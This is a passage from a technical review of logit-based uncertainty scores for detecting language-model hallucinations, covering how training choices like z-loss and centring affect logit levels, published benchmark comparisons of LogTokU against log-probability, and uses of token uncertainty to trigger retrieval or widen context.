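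The mean logit also fell at both stages even though the model was learning from more data, so the logits did not accumulate evidence on average. The highest logit grew relative to the mean, and the probabilities retain that difference. In a related comparison, the correct token's logit averaged 35.88 after ordinary fine-tuning and the other tokens' logits averaged 2.09, so about 94 per cent of the correct token's logit was its lead over the other tokens' average.

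A drift that affects all positions equally does not change a ranking by EU or by token energy, since all the scores move together. But it makes a fixed threshold unreliable, so anyone using one would have to reset it after each round of training. Hallucination detection depends on how much the level varies from one position to the next, and whether that variation follows the model's knowledge. Chen and colleagues report only averages, which don't show either of these.

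### How developers control the level

Drift can cause trouble because computers store large numbers less precisely, so adding the same amount to every logit can change the probabilities. In an example from Stollenwerk and colleagues, one token has a logit of 128.5 and ten others have logits of 128. The first token should have a probability of 0.142, but if rounding turns 128.5 into 128, its probability drops to 0.091. Such errors can make a training run fail, so developers have several ways to keep logits small, and each affects what a logit score can measure.

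One is z-loss, an extra penalty on the square of log Z:

z-loss = λ × (log Z)²

Walsh and colleagues describe a coefficient λ of 10⁻⁴ for OLMo 2, though their overview of the architecture lists 10⁻⁵. With the larger value, the penalty is 0.041 for (20, 18) and 0.091 for (30, 28), so the total loss is now lower for the first pair. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (Kim, 2026) shows that raising all the logits equally changes the penalty at a rate of 2λ log Z, which is 0.004 for the first pair and 0.006 for the second. Both rates are small, but cross-entropy does not counteract them because it stays the same when all the logits shift equally.

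Z-loss does not supply the constraint that Ma and colleagues were looking for. In an evidential network, training favors large outputs only when they help with classification. Under z-loss, a high overall logit level never brings a benefit that could offset its penalty, so the ideal value of log Z is zero whether the model has seen a question 3,000 times or 3 times.

Successful z-loss training would therefore remove the variation that LogTokU depends on. If log Z were exactly zero, every logit would equal its token's log-probability, which cannot be positive. EU would then be negative, as in the last row of the first table (−7.9), and the logits could not serve as Dirichlet parameters, which must be positive. Applying the formula for the average anyway would give the more likely token −0.13/−2.25, or 0.06, and the less likely one 0.94. Token energy and spilled energy would still be usable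 because both would reduce to ordinary surprise, but free energy would be zero everywhere and carry no information.

Real models don't reach this limit exactly, so log Z still varies. That variation could be useful if log Z is typically further from zero on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. The warning sign would then be a log Z far from zero in either direction, not simply low logits.

Z-loss and similar penalties are common. Besides OLMo 2, Stollenwerk and colleagues list Chameleon among the models trained with z-loss, and Baichuan 2 penalises the square of the largest logit, which LogTokU counts as evidence. The earlier OLMo models had no z-loss, so EU values may not be comparable even within one model family. Walsh and colleagues also found that two implementations of z-loss computed the same penalty but pushed training in different directions, probably because of rounding. This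 did not affect the cross-entropy loss or performance on other tasks.

A more direct approach is to centre the output matrix. Stollenwerk and colleagues subtract μ from every output vector after each training step, which makes the mean logit zero at every position without changing any probability. They tested this on small models with 16 to 221 million parameters, each trained on 13.1 billion tokens at seven learning rates. They measured instability by how much a badly chosen learning rate raised the final loss. For the largest model with separate input and output vectors, instability was 0.412 without any safeguard, 0.109 with z-loss and 0.061 with centring, so a language model evidently doesn't need a common logit level to learn.

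Centring would not break LogTokU's formula, because in a large vocabulary the top logits lie far above the mean. But in a centred model every logit can be calculated from the log-probabilities, so softmax discards no information. Any success LogTokU had there could not come from recovering information that softmax discards. Z-loss would have the same effect if it held log Z at exactly zero, but in practice log Z varies, so softmax can still discard information.

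Gemma 2 instead limits each logit with soft-capping, which replaces z with 30 × tanh(z/30) before softmax. This leaves small logits almost unchanged and keeps large ones below 30. It also means that adding a constant to every logit before the cap can change the probabilities, so the loss can depend on the overall level. For example, the pair (20, 18) becomes (17.5, 16.1), with a top probability of 0.80, while (30, 28) becomes (22.8, 22.0), with a top probability of 0.71. Here the higher level makes the model less confident. Anyone computing a logit score for a soft-capped model should state whether the logits come from before or after the cap.

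### Removing the shared component

One can settle whether the common level helps detection by subtracting it from the logits and checking whether detection gets worse. The subtraction changes no predictions, and the test needs no new training.

Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) showed in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* that the subtraction works on real models. They wanted to quantise output matrices, which means storing them with fewer bits per number, and looked for equivalent matrices that the rounding would distort less. Their method subtracts t × μ from every output vector. Setting t = 0 leaves the matrix unchanged, and setting t = 1 makes the mean logit zero.

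The check covered seven models, including Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5 and BLOOM-1.7B. Before quantisation, the shifted matrices reproduced the original probabilities almost perfectly, with a KL divergence of around 10⁻⁹ or less. Gemma 4 soft-caps its logits, so the shared component must be added back before the cap is applied.

The best value for Phi-4-mini was t = 4. With simple rounding to four bits, it cut the divergence from the original model's predictions from 1.23 to 0.35. It also turns a mean logit of μ · h into −3 μ · h, which reverses the order of positions by common level and triples the differences between them. If the level carries information about reliability, a logit detector tuned on the original model would use that information with the wrong sign, even though setting t = 4 brought the compressed model's predictions closer to the original's.

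A test for hallucination detection could use the same operation.

1. Generate one answer to each question, label the answers as right or wrong, and save the logits at every position.
2. Subtract the mean logit at each position and confirm that the probabilities have not changed.
3. Compute LogTokU or an energy score from the original logits and again from the centred ones, using the same tokens and the same rule for combining them.
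4. Compare the AUROCs, and also measure the AUROC of the mean logit alone.

If centring left the AUROC unchanged, the score's success would have to come from information in the probabilities. If the AUROC fell, the common level would be contributing useful information, and if it rose, the level would have been adding noise. Repeating the test with t = 2, which reverses the sign of the level, would check this, because reversing a useful level should push the AUROC below its centred value.

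A fall in AUROC would not by itself show that the level carries evidence strength, because the level could also vary with a token's place in the answer or with the kind of word that comes next. In image captioning, word position alone predicted errors about as well as several internal detectors, so the test should include position and answer length as baselines. One could also run the thought experiment by training a small model on invented facts that appear 3 times or 3,000 times and measuring the mean logit for each group. If the level did not differ between groups once the probabilities matched, it would not carry evidence strength in the sense of Ma and colleagues.

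No published study of hallucination detection appears to have run the removal test. In the nearest work, *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) looks for signs that a model's reasoning is about to fail. It leaves the level out of its mathematical analysis because a shift common to all logits does not change the probabilities. Its warning sign, a sudden change from one next-token distribution to the next, depends only on the probabilities. This suggests that a signal can be useful without the level, though including the level might have improved it.

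Comparing a logit score with the log-probability of the same tokens is easier than centring the logits, but only partly replaces it. Log-probability subtracts log Z from each logit, and log Z depends on both the common level and the mean log-probability. If the logit score performs no better than log-probability, the level is probably of little practical use for that task. If it performs better, only centring can show whether the level or the mean log-probability was responsible.

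## How logit-evidence scores compare with log-probability in tests

Published tests disagree about whether LogTokU detects wrong answers better than log-probability does. Ma and colleagues found it better on all six models they tried, while Zhou and colleagues found it better in only two of nine comparisons. Neither group removed the common level from the logits, so their results cannot show whether that level helps. The tests also differ in how they label answers as correct and which tokens they average, and both choices greatly affect the results.

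### LogTokU on TruthfulQA

Ma and colleagues tested six open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on TruthfulQA. Each model generated one greedy answer per question, plus ten sampled answers at temperature 0.5 for the methods that need them.

An answer counted as correct if its BLEURT score was above 0.5. BLEURT is a neural network trained on human ratings to score how closely a text matches a reference in meaning. It does not check facts, so a wrong answer can pass if it resembles the reference closely enough, and a correct one can fail if it is much longer or worded very differently. The table shows the AUROCs.

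| Model | Log-probability | Entropy | Semantic entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.614 | 0.643 | 0.492 | 0.718 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.537 | 0.798 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.664 | 0.691 | 0.495 | 0.718 |
| LLaMA-3 3B | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.573 | 0.710 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.540 | 0.736 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 0.612 | 0.640 | 0.629 | 0.697 |

LogTokU did best on every model, with an average lead of 0.055 over entropy and 0.082 over log-probability. However, the entropy baseline is unusual because Ma and colleagues define a token's reliability as 1/H and average that, so a single near-certain token can outweigh all the others. Tokens with entropies of 2, 2 and 0.001 have an average 1/H of about 334, while three tokens with entropies of 0.1 average only 10 and so rate as less reliable, despite their far lower mean entropy. The log-probability baseline doesn't have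 this problem, which makes it the better comparison.

The sampling methods did surprisingly badly. Semantic entropy was within 0.04 of chance on four of the six models. Length-normalised entropy, which averages the surprisal of the sampled answers, was below chance on all six, at 0.412 to 0.477. This is odd because a closely related quantity, the mean log-probability of the greedy answer, reached 0.661 on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, where length-normalised entropy scored 0.441. A reversed sign or another implementation error could explain the difference.

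Ma and colleagues suggest that sampling methods fail when a model has learned several suitable answers. The low sampling temperature of 0.5 may also have contributed. Farquhar and colleagues sample at temperature 1. At 0.5, a model repeats its most likely answer more often, so more questions tie at a semantic entropy of zero.

### Nine comparisons with log-probability

Zhou and colleagues tested three models on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and a set of mathematics questions, without supporting passages. They used a language model to judge whether each answer matched the reference. The log-probability column below shows the mean over all tokens in the answer, and the probe is a classifier trained on the hidden state of the answer's last token.

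| Model and dataset | Log-probability | LogTokU | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9B, TruthfulQA | 0.597 | 0.541 | 0.706 |
| Fanar1-9B, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.683 | 0.739 |
| Fanar1-9B, mathematics | 0.757 | 0.666 | 0.790 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 0.591 | 0.642 | 0.794 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.773 | 0.812 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.635 | 0.565 | 0.703 |
| Gemma3-12B, TruthfulQA | 0.545 | 0.489 | 0.728 |
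| Gemma3-12B, TriviaQA | 0.806 | 0.611 | 0.810 |
| Gemma3-12B, mathematics | 0.683 | 0.791 | 0.834 |
| Mean | 0.685 | 0.640 | 0.768 |

LogTokU beat log-probability only for Qwen on TruthfulQA and Gemma on mathematics. P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, averaged 0.642, about the same as LogTokU. The table has no confidence intervals, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence, but log-probability's lead of 0.195 for Gemma on TriviaQA is large enough to take seriously.

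The paper describes LogTokU's performance for Gemma on TruthfulQA as strong, but its table gives a score of 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. The description would fit Gemma's score of 0.791 on mathematics.

The last-token probe did best in eight of the nine rows. Zhou and colleagues also tried other probes, and the best probe for each row always came first. But picking the best probe after seeing the results makes probes look better than they would in use.

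### Further results from LogTokU's developers

A later paper, *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, mainly studies small proxy models, but it also tests LogTokU directly on two larger models, LLaMA-2-70B and Qwen3-32B. Two of LogTokU's developers, including Ma, worked on this paper with Cui and colleagues. The test used 800 questions from each of three datasets, including the biomedical dataset BioASQ. The labels came from BLEURT for TruthfulQA and from a language model for the other two datasets.

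| Model and dataset | Log-probability | Entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, TruthfulQA | 0.659 | 0.673 | 0.722 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, BioASQ | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.590 |
| LLaMA-2-70B, TriviaQA | 0.601 | 0.593 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-32B, BioASQ | 0.639 | 0.647 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-32B, TriviaQA | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.752 |

LogTokU beat log-probability in all six rows and entropy in four. Most of these figures have a reported margin of ±0.03 to ±0.05, and only LogTokU's lead for Qwen3 on TriviaQA clearly exceeds that. That lead is the best evidence for LogTokU in this test because it doesn't depend on BLEURT and comes from a dataset where LogTokU did poorly in Zhou and colleagues' test. Still, this test is not an independent replication.

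### Energy scores and other logit baselines

Independent comparisons are scarce. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, but includes neither LogTokU nor an energy score. *HIDE and Seek* and *RePPL* (2025) both use energy as a baseline beside perplexity, but with opposite signs. *HIDE and Seek* defines it as −log Z, so a large log Z indicates low risk, while *RePPL* averages log Z without the minus sign. If higher values count as greater risk in both papers, a detector with an AUROC of 0.60 under one definition would score 0.40 under the other.

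*UT-ACA* tests evidence strength indirectly, with two binary evidential detectors. One uses the Dirichlet distribution's average probability for the "uncertain" class and reached a mean accuracy of 71 per cent. The other uses the Dirichlet uncertainty mass, which LogTokU's EU imitates, and reached only 58 per cent. This was barely better than the untrained standard deviation of the top ten logits, which does not change when all ten rise or fall by the same amount. In this test, the total amount of evidence was a much weaker signal than its division between the two classes. The result may not carry over to LogTokU, because these detectors divide evidence between two classes and not among candidate tokens.

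### How correctness labels change the results

Ma and colleagues also repeated their TruthfulQA analysis with different labels. Instead of BLEURT, they used Llama-3-8B to judge whether each answer agreed with any of the references. The table gives the average AUROC over the same six models.

| Score | BLEURT labels | Language-model labels |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.648 | 0.561 |
| Entropy | 0.675 | 0.582 |
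| Semantic entropy | 0.544 | 0.569 |
| LogTokU | 0.730 | 0.610 |

With the new labels, LogTokU's lead over entropy fell by about half, to 0.028. Semantic entropy improved while the other scores got worse, so it was almost level with entropy. For the largest LLaMA-2, a version of semantic entropy that counts answers matched LogTokU at 0.567. An 8-billion-parameter judge also makes mistakes, and random mistakes would pull every AUROC towards 0.5. But they would not move semantic entropy's AUROC further above 0.5, so BLEURT had probably made semantic entropy look worse than it was.

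The labels explain part of the disagreement with Zhou and colleagues, who also used a language model as judge. LogTokU averaged 0.557 in their TruthfulQA tests, much closer to 0.610 than to 0.730. The methods still rank differently, since LogTokU beat log-probability by 0.049 in the relabelled test but trailed it by 0.020 in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found similar effects with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. It compared ROUGE labels with those from a language model on three question-answering datasets. For Llama, perplexity's average AUROC barely changed, from 0.715 with ROUGE to 0.725 with the language model. Eigenscore, which measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers vary, fell from 0.763 to 0.686, and another score, eRank, fell from 0.765 to 0.638. Switching from ROUGE to the language model therefore moved perplexity from below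 both scores to above them. Liang and colleagues note that papers often don't state their rule for correctness explicitly, even though researchers compare their results.

Refusals can also affect the results. Li and colleagues exclude them, while the judges in the other two studies had to mark every answer as right or wrong. A model may assign a high probability to a stock phrase like "I don't know", so marking it as wrong can count it as a confident error.

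### Which tokens to average

Ma and colleagues varied the number of tokens averaged on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 with BLEURT labels, and their results also show how much LogTokU's lead depends on that number.

| Least reliable tokens averaged | Log-probability | Entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.499 | 0.566 | 0.657 |
| 10 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.738 |
| 25 | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.798 |
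| all | 0.661 | 0.688 | 0.691 |

With all tokens included, LogTokU's lead was only 0.003 over entropy and 0.029 over log-probability. Its lead when only the least reliable tokens are averaged may come from better token selection, since each score picks its own tokens. Answer length may also contribute. If token reliability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every answer, a 25-token answer averages all its tokens and scores about 0.50, while a 100-token answer averages only its 25 least reliable tokens and scores about 0.13, although its tokens are no less reliable overall.

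An average over the 25 worst tokens therefore penalises long answers. If long answers also tend to fall below the BLEURT cut-off because they differ more from a short reference, the penalty will look like successful error detection. Many answers must have had more than 25 tokens, or the last two rows of the table would be nearly the same. The penalty applies to all three scores, so it does not by itself explain why LogTokU does best. But the comparison has no length baseline. Villani and colleagues list answer length as a detector, alongside perplexity, and including it here would show how much of the AUROC length accounts for.

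Zhou and colleagues asked for answers as concise as possible and averaged over the ten least reliable tokens. For answers of ten tokens or fewer, LogTokU and log-probability were therefore both averaged over all the tokens. This is a fairer comparison of the two scores, and it resembles the all-token row above, where LogTokU's advantage nearly disappeared. First-token confidence would also be a natural baseline for answers this short.

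The two groups also combined AU and EU differently. Ma and colleagues average 1/(AU × EU), while Zhou and colleagues average −(AU × EU). These formulas always rank single tokens in the same order, but they can rank whole answers differently. Suppose the products AU × EU are 0.02 and 0.20 for the two tokens of one answer, and 0.08 for both tokens of another. The first formula gives 27.5 and 12.5, so the first answer looks more reliable. The second gives −0.11 and −0.08, which reverses the order. Cui and colleagues also use the second formula, so it is unlikely to be a misreading of the method.

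*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) avoids some of these problems by computing logit and probability baselines over the same exact answer tokens. A token's position within an error may also matter, because once a model has written the first part of a wrong name, the rest is often easy to predict. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) scores the first token of a hallucinated passage separately from those that follow.

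### A small model scoring a larger one

One result from Cui and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that logits record a model's own experience. They fed LLaMA-2-70B's TruthfulQA answers through an ordinary LLaMA-3 model with 3 billion parameters and computed uncertainty from the small model's logits. The AUROC was 0.780, compared with 0.722 for LogTokU on the large model's own logits. The small model also did better on Qwen3-32B's answers, by 0.723 to 0.660.

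If a model's logits measure its knowledge, another model's logits should usually predict its errors less well. Cui and colleagues suggest that small models are less overconfident. The small model's logits may also reflect features of the text, such as its length or how ordinary it sounds, that happen to predict the BLEURT label.

The result was different on TriviaQA, where a language model supplied the labels. Qwen3-32B's own logits reached 0.752, and a small model trained to imitate Qwen3 reached 0.694. The direct comparison between an untrained small model and the large one covers only TruthfulQA, so it is unclear how general the puzzle is.

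### Datasets and model families

Log-probability's performance varies so much between tasks and models that a lead in one test is weak evidence of a lead in the next. Li and colleagues used the same pipeline throughout, and GPT-4o mini labelled every answer. The table compares perplexity with SAPLMA, a classifier trained on hidden states, for two Llama models.

| Task | Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | SAPLMA, Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity, Llama 3.2 3B | SAPLMA, Llama 3.2 3B |
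|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.760 | 0.810 | 0.712 | 0.760 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.708 | 0.780 | 0.621 | 0.703 |
| Summarisation | 0.644 | 0.666 | 0.579 | 0.566 |
| Mathematics | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.666 | 0.765 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.645 | 0.699 | 0.513 | 0.786 |
| Code | 0.638 | 0.712 | 0.544 | 0.732 |
| Use of software tools | 0.832 | 0.932 | 0.658 | 0.858 |
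| Multilingual questions | 0.692 | 0.682 | 0.791 | 0.680 |

Perplexity's AUROC ranges from 0.513 to 0.832, a spread much larger than any of LogTokU's leads. SAPLMA usually wins, but it trails perplexity on multilingual questions for both models and on summarisation for the smaller one. The Qwen3 results in the same benchmark need more caution because, in five of the 16 combinations of model and task, perplexity has exactly the same AUROC as an entropy score computed from five samples, which may be a copying error.

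Small samples add to the problem. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tested detectors on compressed 3-billion-parameter models with 200 TriviaQA questions each. For Llama, a simple measure of word overlap between samples had the highest AUROC, at 0.836, ahead of semantic entropy at 0.691. For Qwen, semantic entropy was highest, at 0.892. But Llama answered only twelve questions correctly and Qwen only five. With five correct answers, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom lowers the AUROC by 0.2, so the change in order could easily be chance.

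Distillation might affect how well LogTokU works, but it does not by itself explain where the method succeeds and where it fails. Ma and colleagues say that LogTokU does not work on distilled models, and Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, which could explain the poor Gemma results. But Meta also used the logits of larger models to train the 3-billion-parameter Llama that Ma and colleagues tested, and LogTokU still beat entropy on that model under both sets of labels, by 0.024 and 0.014. The same small model produced the good results on answers from LLaMA-2-70B.

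### From open models to commercial services

Most of these tests used open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had 70 billion. LogTokU's lead over entropy shows no consistent trend with model size. It fell from 0.075 to 0.028 between the smallest and largest LLaMA-2 models but rose from 0.024 to 0.057 between the smallest and largest LLaMA-3 models. These results therefore give little basis for predicting how LogTokU would perform on today's much stronger commercial models. Those models also write long answers and carry out multi-step tasks, which short factual questions do not test.

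Outside researchers can rarely run the test on commercial models, because most services do not return logits. If a service returns log-probabilities, users can compute perplexity, entropy over the listed candidates and first-token confidence, but not LogTokU or an energy score, because log-probabilities do not reveal the logits' common level.

Interfaces that let users add a bias to a token's logit do not get around this. Adding b to the logit of a token with probability p changes its probability to

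p′ = exp(b) × p / (1 − p + exp(b) × p)

If a token's probability p is 0.2 and a bias b with exp(b) = 4 is added to its logit, its new probability is 0.8/1.6, or 0.5, whether the original logit was 20 or 30. The new probability depends only on p and b, so repeating the experiment with other tokens or biases cannot reveal the level shared by all the logits. Changing the temperature doesn't help because it only rescales the differences between logits.

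A proxy model partly gets around the restriction. Cui and colleagues trained one to imitate GPT-4's answers and scored those answers with the proxy's logits. The AUROC was 0.808 on TruthfulQA, 0.699 on BioASQ and 0.689 on TriviaQA. Semantic entropy, computed from ten GPT-4 answers, scored 0.496, 0.658 and 0.576. The main comparison does not include the proxy's log-probability for the same answers, so it cannot show whether treating the proxy's logits as evidence improves on log-probability. Developers of commercial models have the full logits and could compare LogTokU with log-probability directly.

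## Using token uncertainty to steer generation and other tasks

A system that scores every token can act before the answer is finished. When a score crosses a threshold, the system might sample more cautiously, give one answer instead of two, look up a document, decline to answer or ask a person. Whether this works depends on how well the score identifies the places that need attention and how much the action improves them. Retrieving an irrelevant document doesn't help even if the score flagged the right place, and an effective action can raise accuracy even when many flags are false. Such a system usually misses confident errors because their scores never cross the threshold.

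### Setting a threshold from costs

Suppose a company's model answers 1,000 customer questions, and a member of staff can check any answer before it goes out. A check costs 1 unit and catches every error, while an error that reaches a customer costs 10. A check pays for itself when

probability of an error × 10 > 1

so the company should check answers that have more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. LogTokU's reliability is not a probability, and raw token probabilities are often miscalibrated, so the company first has to measure error rates on a labelled sample. The numbers below are invented.

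| Uncertainty score | Answers | Wrong | Error rate | Total cost if staff check this band and all above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 100 | 60 | 60% | 920 |
| High | 200 | 50 | 25% | 620 |
| Low | 300 | 24 | 8% | 680 |
| Lowest | 400 | 8 | 2% | 1,000 |

With no checks, the cost would be 1,420. Checking only the top two bands costs the least. If an error cost 20, the break-even rate would fall from 10 to 5 per cent, and the third band would be worth checking too. If instead staff caught only half the errors in what they checked, the rate would double to 20 per cent.

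The model was confident in the eight wrong answers in the lowest band. Checking all 400 answers there would cost 400 and save 80, so the cheapest policy is to leave them unchecked and accept the eight errors. If the band contained 60 errors, checking would save more than it cost, even though the score rates these answers as the safest.

The choice of threshold also depends on how common errors are. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested perplexity on answers written from retrieved passages, where some answers contained a deliberately inserted unsupported detail. They looked for thresholds at which at least 95 per cent of flagged answers were unsupported. Such thresholds caught a median of 37 per cent of the unsupported answers. If half the test answers were unsupported, they would also flag about 2 per cent of the supported ones. In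 a system where only 5 per cent of answers are unsupported, the same threshold would produce about as many false alarms as correct flags.

### One emotion label or two

Ma and colleagues propose lowering the sampling temperature where LogTokU's epistemic uncertainty (EU) is high. In the textbook example, halving the temperature cuts the probability of the least likely word, "that", from 0.08 to 0.02. This makes unlikely tokens rarer but doesn't give the model any new knowledge. If the leading token is wrong, the model becomes more likely to choose it.

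Their experiment tests a simpler form of the idea on SemEval, a set of tweets that can each express several of eleven emotions. The prompt ends where the name of an emotion should begin. The system takes the most probable emotion at that position as the first label and adds the second most probable only when EU is low. A correct second label earns an extra point, and a wrong one can cancel the point earned by the first. The percentages below are normalised point totals, not accuracies.

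| Model | Always one label | Always two | Probability rule | Entropy rule | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 77.5 | 77.3 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 85.9 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 74.2 | 73.7 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 70.0 | 64.3 | 69.9 | 69.9 | 76.2 |
| LLaMA-3 3B | 71.1 | 79.4 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 83.9 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 79.1 | 91.9 | 93.1 | 94.8 | 97.6 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 77.2 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 84.0 | 89.1 |

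LogTokU scores highest on every model, but its lead over entropy ranges from 11.4 points on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 to 1.6 on the smallest LLaMA-3.

The two baselines use opposite rules. The probability rule adds a second label when the top probability is high, while the entropy rule adds one when entropy is high, which usually means the top probability is low. The probability rule is an odd choice for this task, because if the first emotion has a probability of 0.99, the second has at most 0.01 and is unlikely to be right. The entropy rule makes more sense, but it is unclear whether the experiment followed it. In a further analysis, for every method, Ma and colleagues gave second labels to the least uncertain tweets first, which reverses the stated entropy rule. The probability-based scores lost points at the start, as expected for tweets with a single dominant emotion.

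LogTokU may have an advantage here that is unrelated to lost evidence strength. With logits of (20, 10, 10), the top candidate has almost all the probability and EU is 0.070. With logits of (20, 19, 10), the runner-up has a probability of 0.27 and EU is 0.058. A low-EU rule therefore favours the tweet with a credible second label, while the probability rule favours the other one. A fairer baseline would be the probability of the second label itself, which the comparison omits.

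The point totals measure performance on the task, and the paper reports no separate figure for how well EU distinguishes right second labels from wrong ones. Confident errors do more damage here than in most schemes. When a wrong second emotion has large logits, low EU leads the system to add it, and a tweet that would have earned a point may earn none. A wrong first label stays in place regardless of EU.

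### Widening the context for an uncertain token

*UT-ACA* addresses how much of a very long document a model should attend to when generating each token. Attending to only a few blocks at each step saves computation, but some tokens need more of the document than others.

1. The model proposes a token using the current selection of blocks.
2. A detector estimates whether the token is correct, part of an "I don't know" reply, or a hallucination.
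3. If either of the last two is more probable than "correct", the system discards the token, enlarges the selection to its maximum and generates the token again.
4. Otherwise it keeps the token and usually reduces the selection for the next one.

The detector combines the gap between the top two logits with the model's hidden states, and a small recurrent network carries information forward from earlier tokens. Its developers trained it on 10,000 short texts about fictional people, using labels assigned by another model and checked by people. It classified 83 per cent of tokens correctly and found 90 per cent of the uncertain ones. Using logits alone, the gap between the top two found only 48 per cent of uncertain tokens, and the standard deviation of the top ten found 36 per cent. One reason logits alone miss so many is that a model can write "I don't know" with a large gap between its top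 two logits, so a missing fact can look like a well-supported one.

In the main test of the whole system, Llama 3.1 8B had to find six facts in each of 100 fictional biographies, which were padded with Wikipedia text to an average of 252,000 tokens. The fixed windows come from InfLLM, an existing method that retrieves the same number of blocks at every step.

| Window | Mean document tokens in use | Accuracy | Total time |
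|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 128 | 25.8% | 95.8 s |
| Adaptive | 123 | 45.2% | 98.4 s |
| Fixed | 256 | 51.2% | 97.5 s |
| Adaptive | 218 | 62.2% | 99.6 s |
| Adaptive | 344 | 70.5% | 100.7 s |
| Adaptive | 498 | 74.6% | 103.0 s |
| Fixed | 512 | 72.3% | 99.6 s |

The benefit is large for small windows and slight for large ones. Because the test used only 100 biographies, the developers do not claim the differences are statistically significant. The adaptive version also takes two to three seconds longer at similar window sizes because it generates some tokens twice.

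Some of the gain may come from the schedule rather than the detector. The system starts with its largest window and shrinks it after each accepted token, so it has plenty of context at the beginning even if the detector flags nothing. The main comparison doesn't include a version that keeps this schedule but ignores the detector, or one that enlarges the window at random.

Removing parts of the detector shows that higher detector accuracy can improve the task score only slightly, or even lower it. A detector using hidden states alone classified 79.0 per cent of tokens correctly, and the system then scored 69.6 per cent on the biographies. Adding the recurrent network raised detector accuracy to 80.1 per cent but lowered the task score to 68.6. The full detector reached 83.4 per cent, 4.4 points more than with hidden states alone, but the task score was only 0.9 points higher, at 70.5.

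The developers also applied the detector to other benchmarks without retraining it. On questions about 8,000-token texts, the adaptive window matched the fixed one at the largest setting (26.9 against 26.8) while using about 30 per cent fewer tokens. At the middle setting, it scored 14.4 against the fixed window's 24.3, so the detector must have left the window too small for many questions.

When the detector misses a confident error, the system keeps the wrong token and then takes context away from the next one, which makes recovery harder.

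### Deciding when to retrieve

Retrieval-augmented generation supplies a model with documents from a search. The search takes time and can bring in irrelevant text, so several systems search only when the model seems unsure. In *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026), the model first answers from memory and searches only if that answer has a low probability. Raising the uncertainty threshold lets more questions skip the search but makes the answers to those questions less accurate. *L-RAG* (2026) instead averages the entropy of the first few tokens, because the entropy of a single token fluctuates too much.

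Longer answers may need a search partway through. A system called FLARE searches when the model generates an improbable token, and DRAGIN also considers how important the token is. These searches may come too late. Li, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty Trends for Timely Retrieval in Dynamic RAG*, examined 100 cases from DRAGIN by hand and found that in about a third of them, DRAGIN searched only after the answer had gone wrong.

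Their alternative, ETC, detects sudden changes in entropy. If three successive tokens have entropies of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the entropy rises by 0.1 and then by 0.7, and the difference between those changes is 0.6. ETC smooths this difference and triggers a search when its size exceeds a threshold tuned on separate data. Entropies of 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2 also give a difference of 0.6, because the changes are −0.7 and −0.1, even though the model is becoming more certain.

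On LLaMA-3 8B, the average score over four question-answering datasets was 0.420 with ETC, 0.320 with DRAGIN and 0.310 with no retrieval. ETC and DRAGIN build their search queries in the same way, so the gap between them mostly reflects when they search. A single search before the model starts writing scored 0.375, well above DRAGIN, so a badly timed trigger can be worse than searching once without one.

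A second group found less benefit from ETC when it ran the same systems on OLMo-2 models (*QuCo-RAG*; Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the percentage of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers that exactly matched the reference.

| When the system searches | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.5 | 24.4 |
| Once, before answering | 28.9 | 29.7 |
| At an improbable token (FLARE) | 26.2 | 15.3 |
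| At an important, uncertain token (DRAGIN) | 28.5 | 19.5 |
| At a sudden change in entropy (ETC) | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| When the training text lacks support (QuCo-RAG) | 41.7 | 35.0 |

ETC did about as well as a single search at the start. Min and colleagues attribute the weak results of uncertainty-based search triggers to errors the model makes confidently. In their example, the model names the wrong film director, "Mario Camerini", with low uncertainty, so DRAGIN does not search. DRAGIN instead flags "II", which the model copied from the question.

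QuCo-RAG decides when to search by counting words in the model's training text instead of using the model's scores. It searches at the start if the names in the question are rare, and again if a generated sentence links two names that never occur near each other in about 4 trillion tokens. These counts directly measure how much relevant material the model has seen, which Ma and colleagues hope the logits record. They would distinguish a subject that appears 3 times in the training data from one that appears 3,000 times. They still cannot verify a claim, because two names may occur together for some other reason, and a popular misconception will have plenty of support. QuCo-RAG also writes its queries differently, so its gain in the table is not due only to the timing of its searches.

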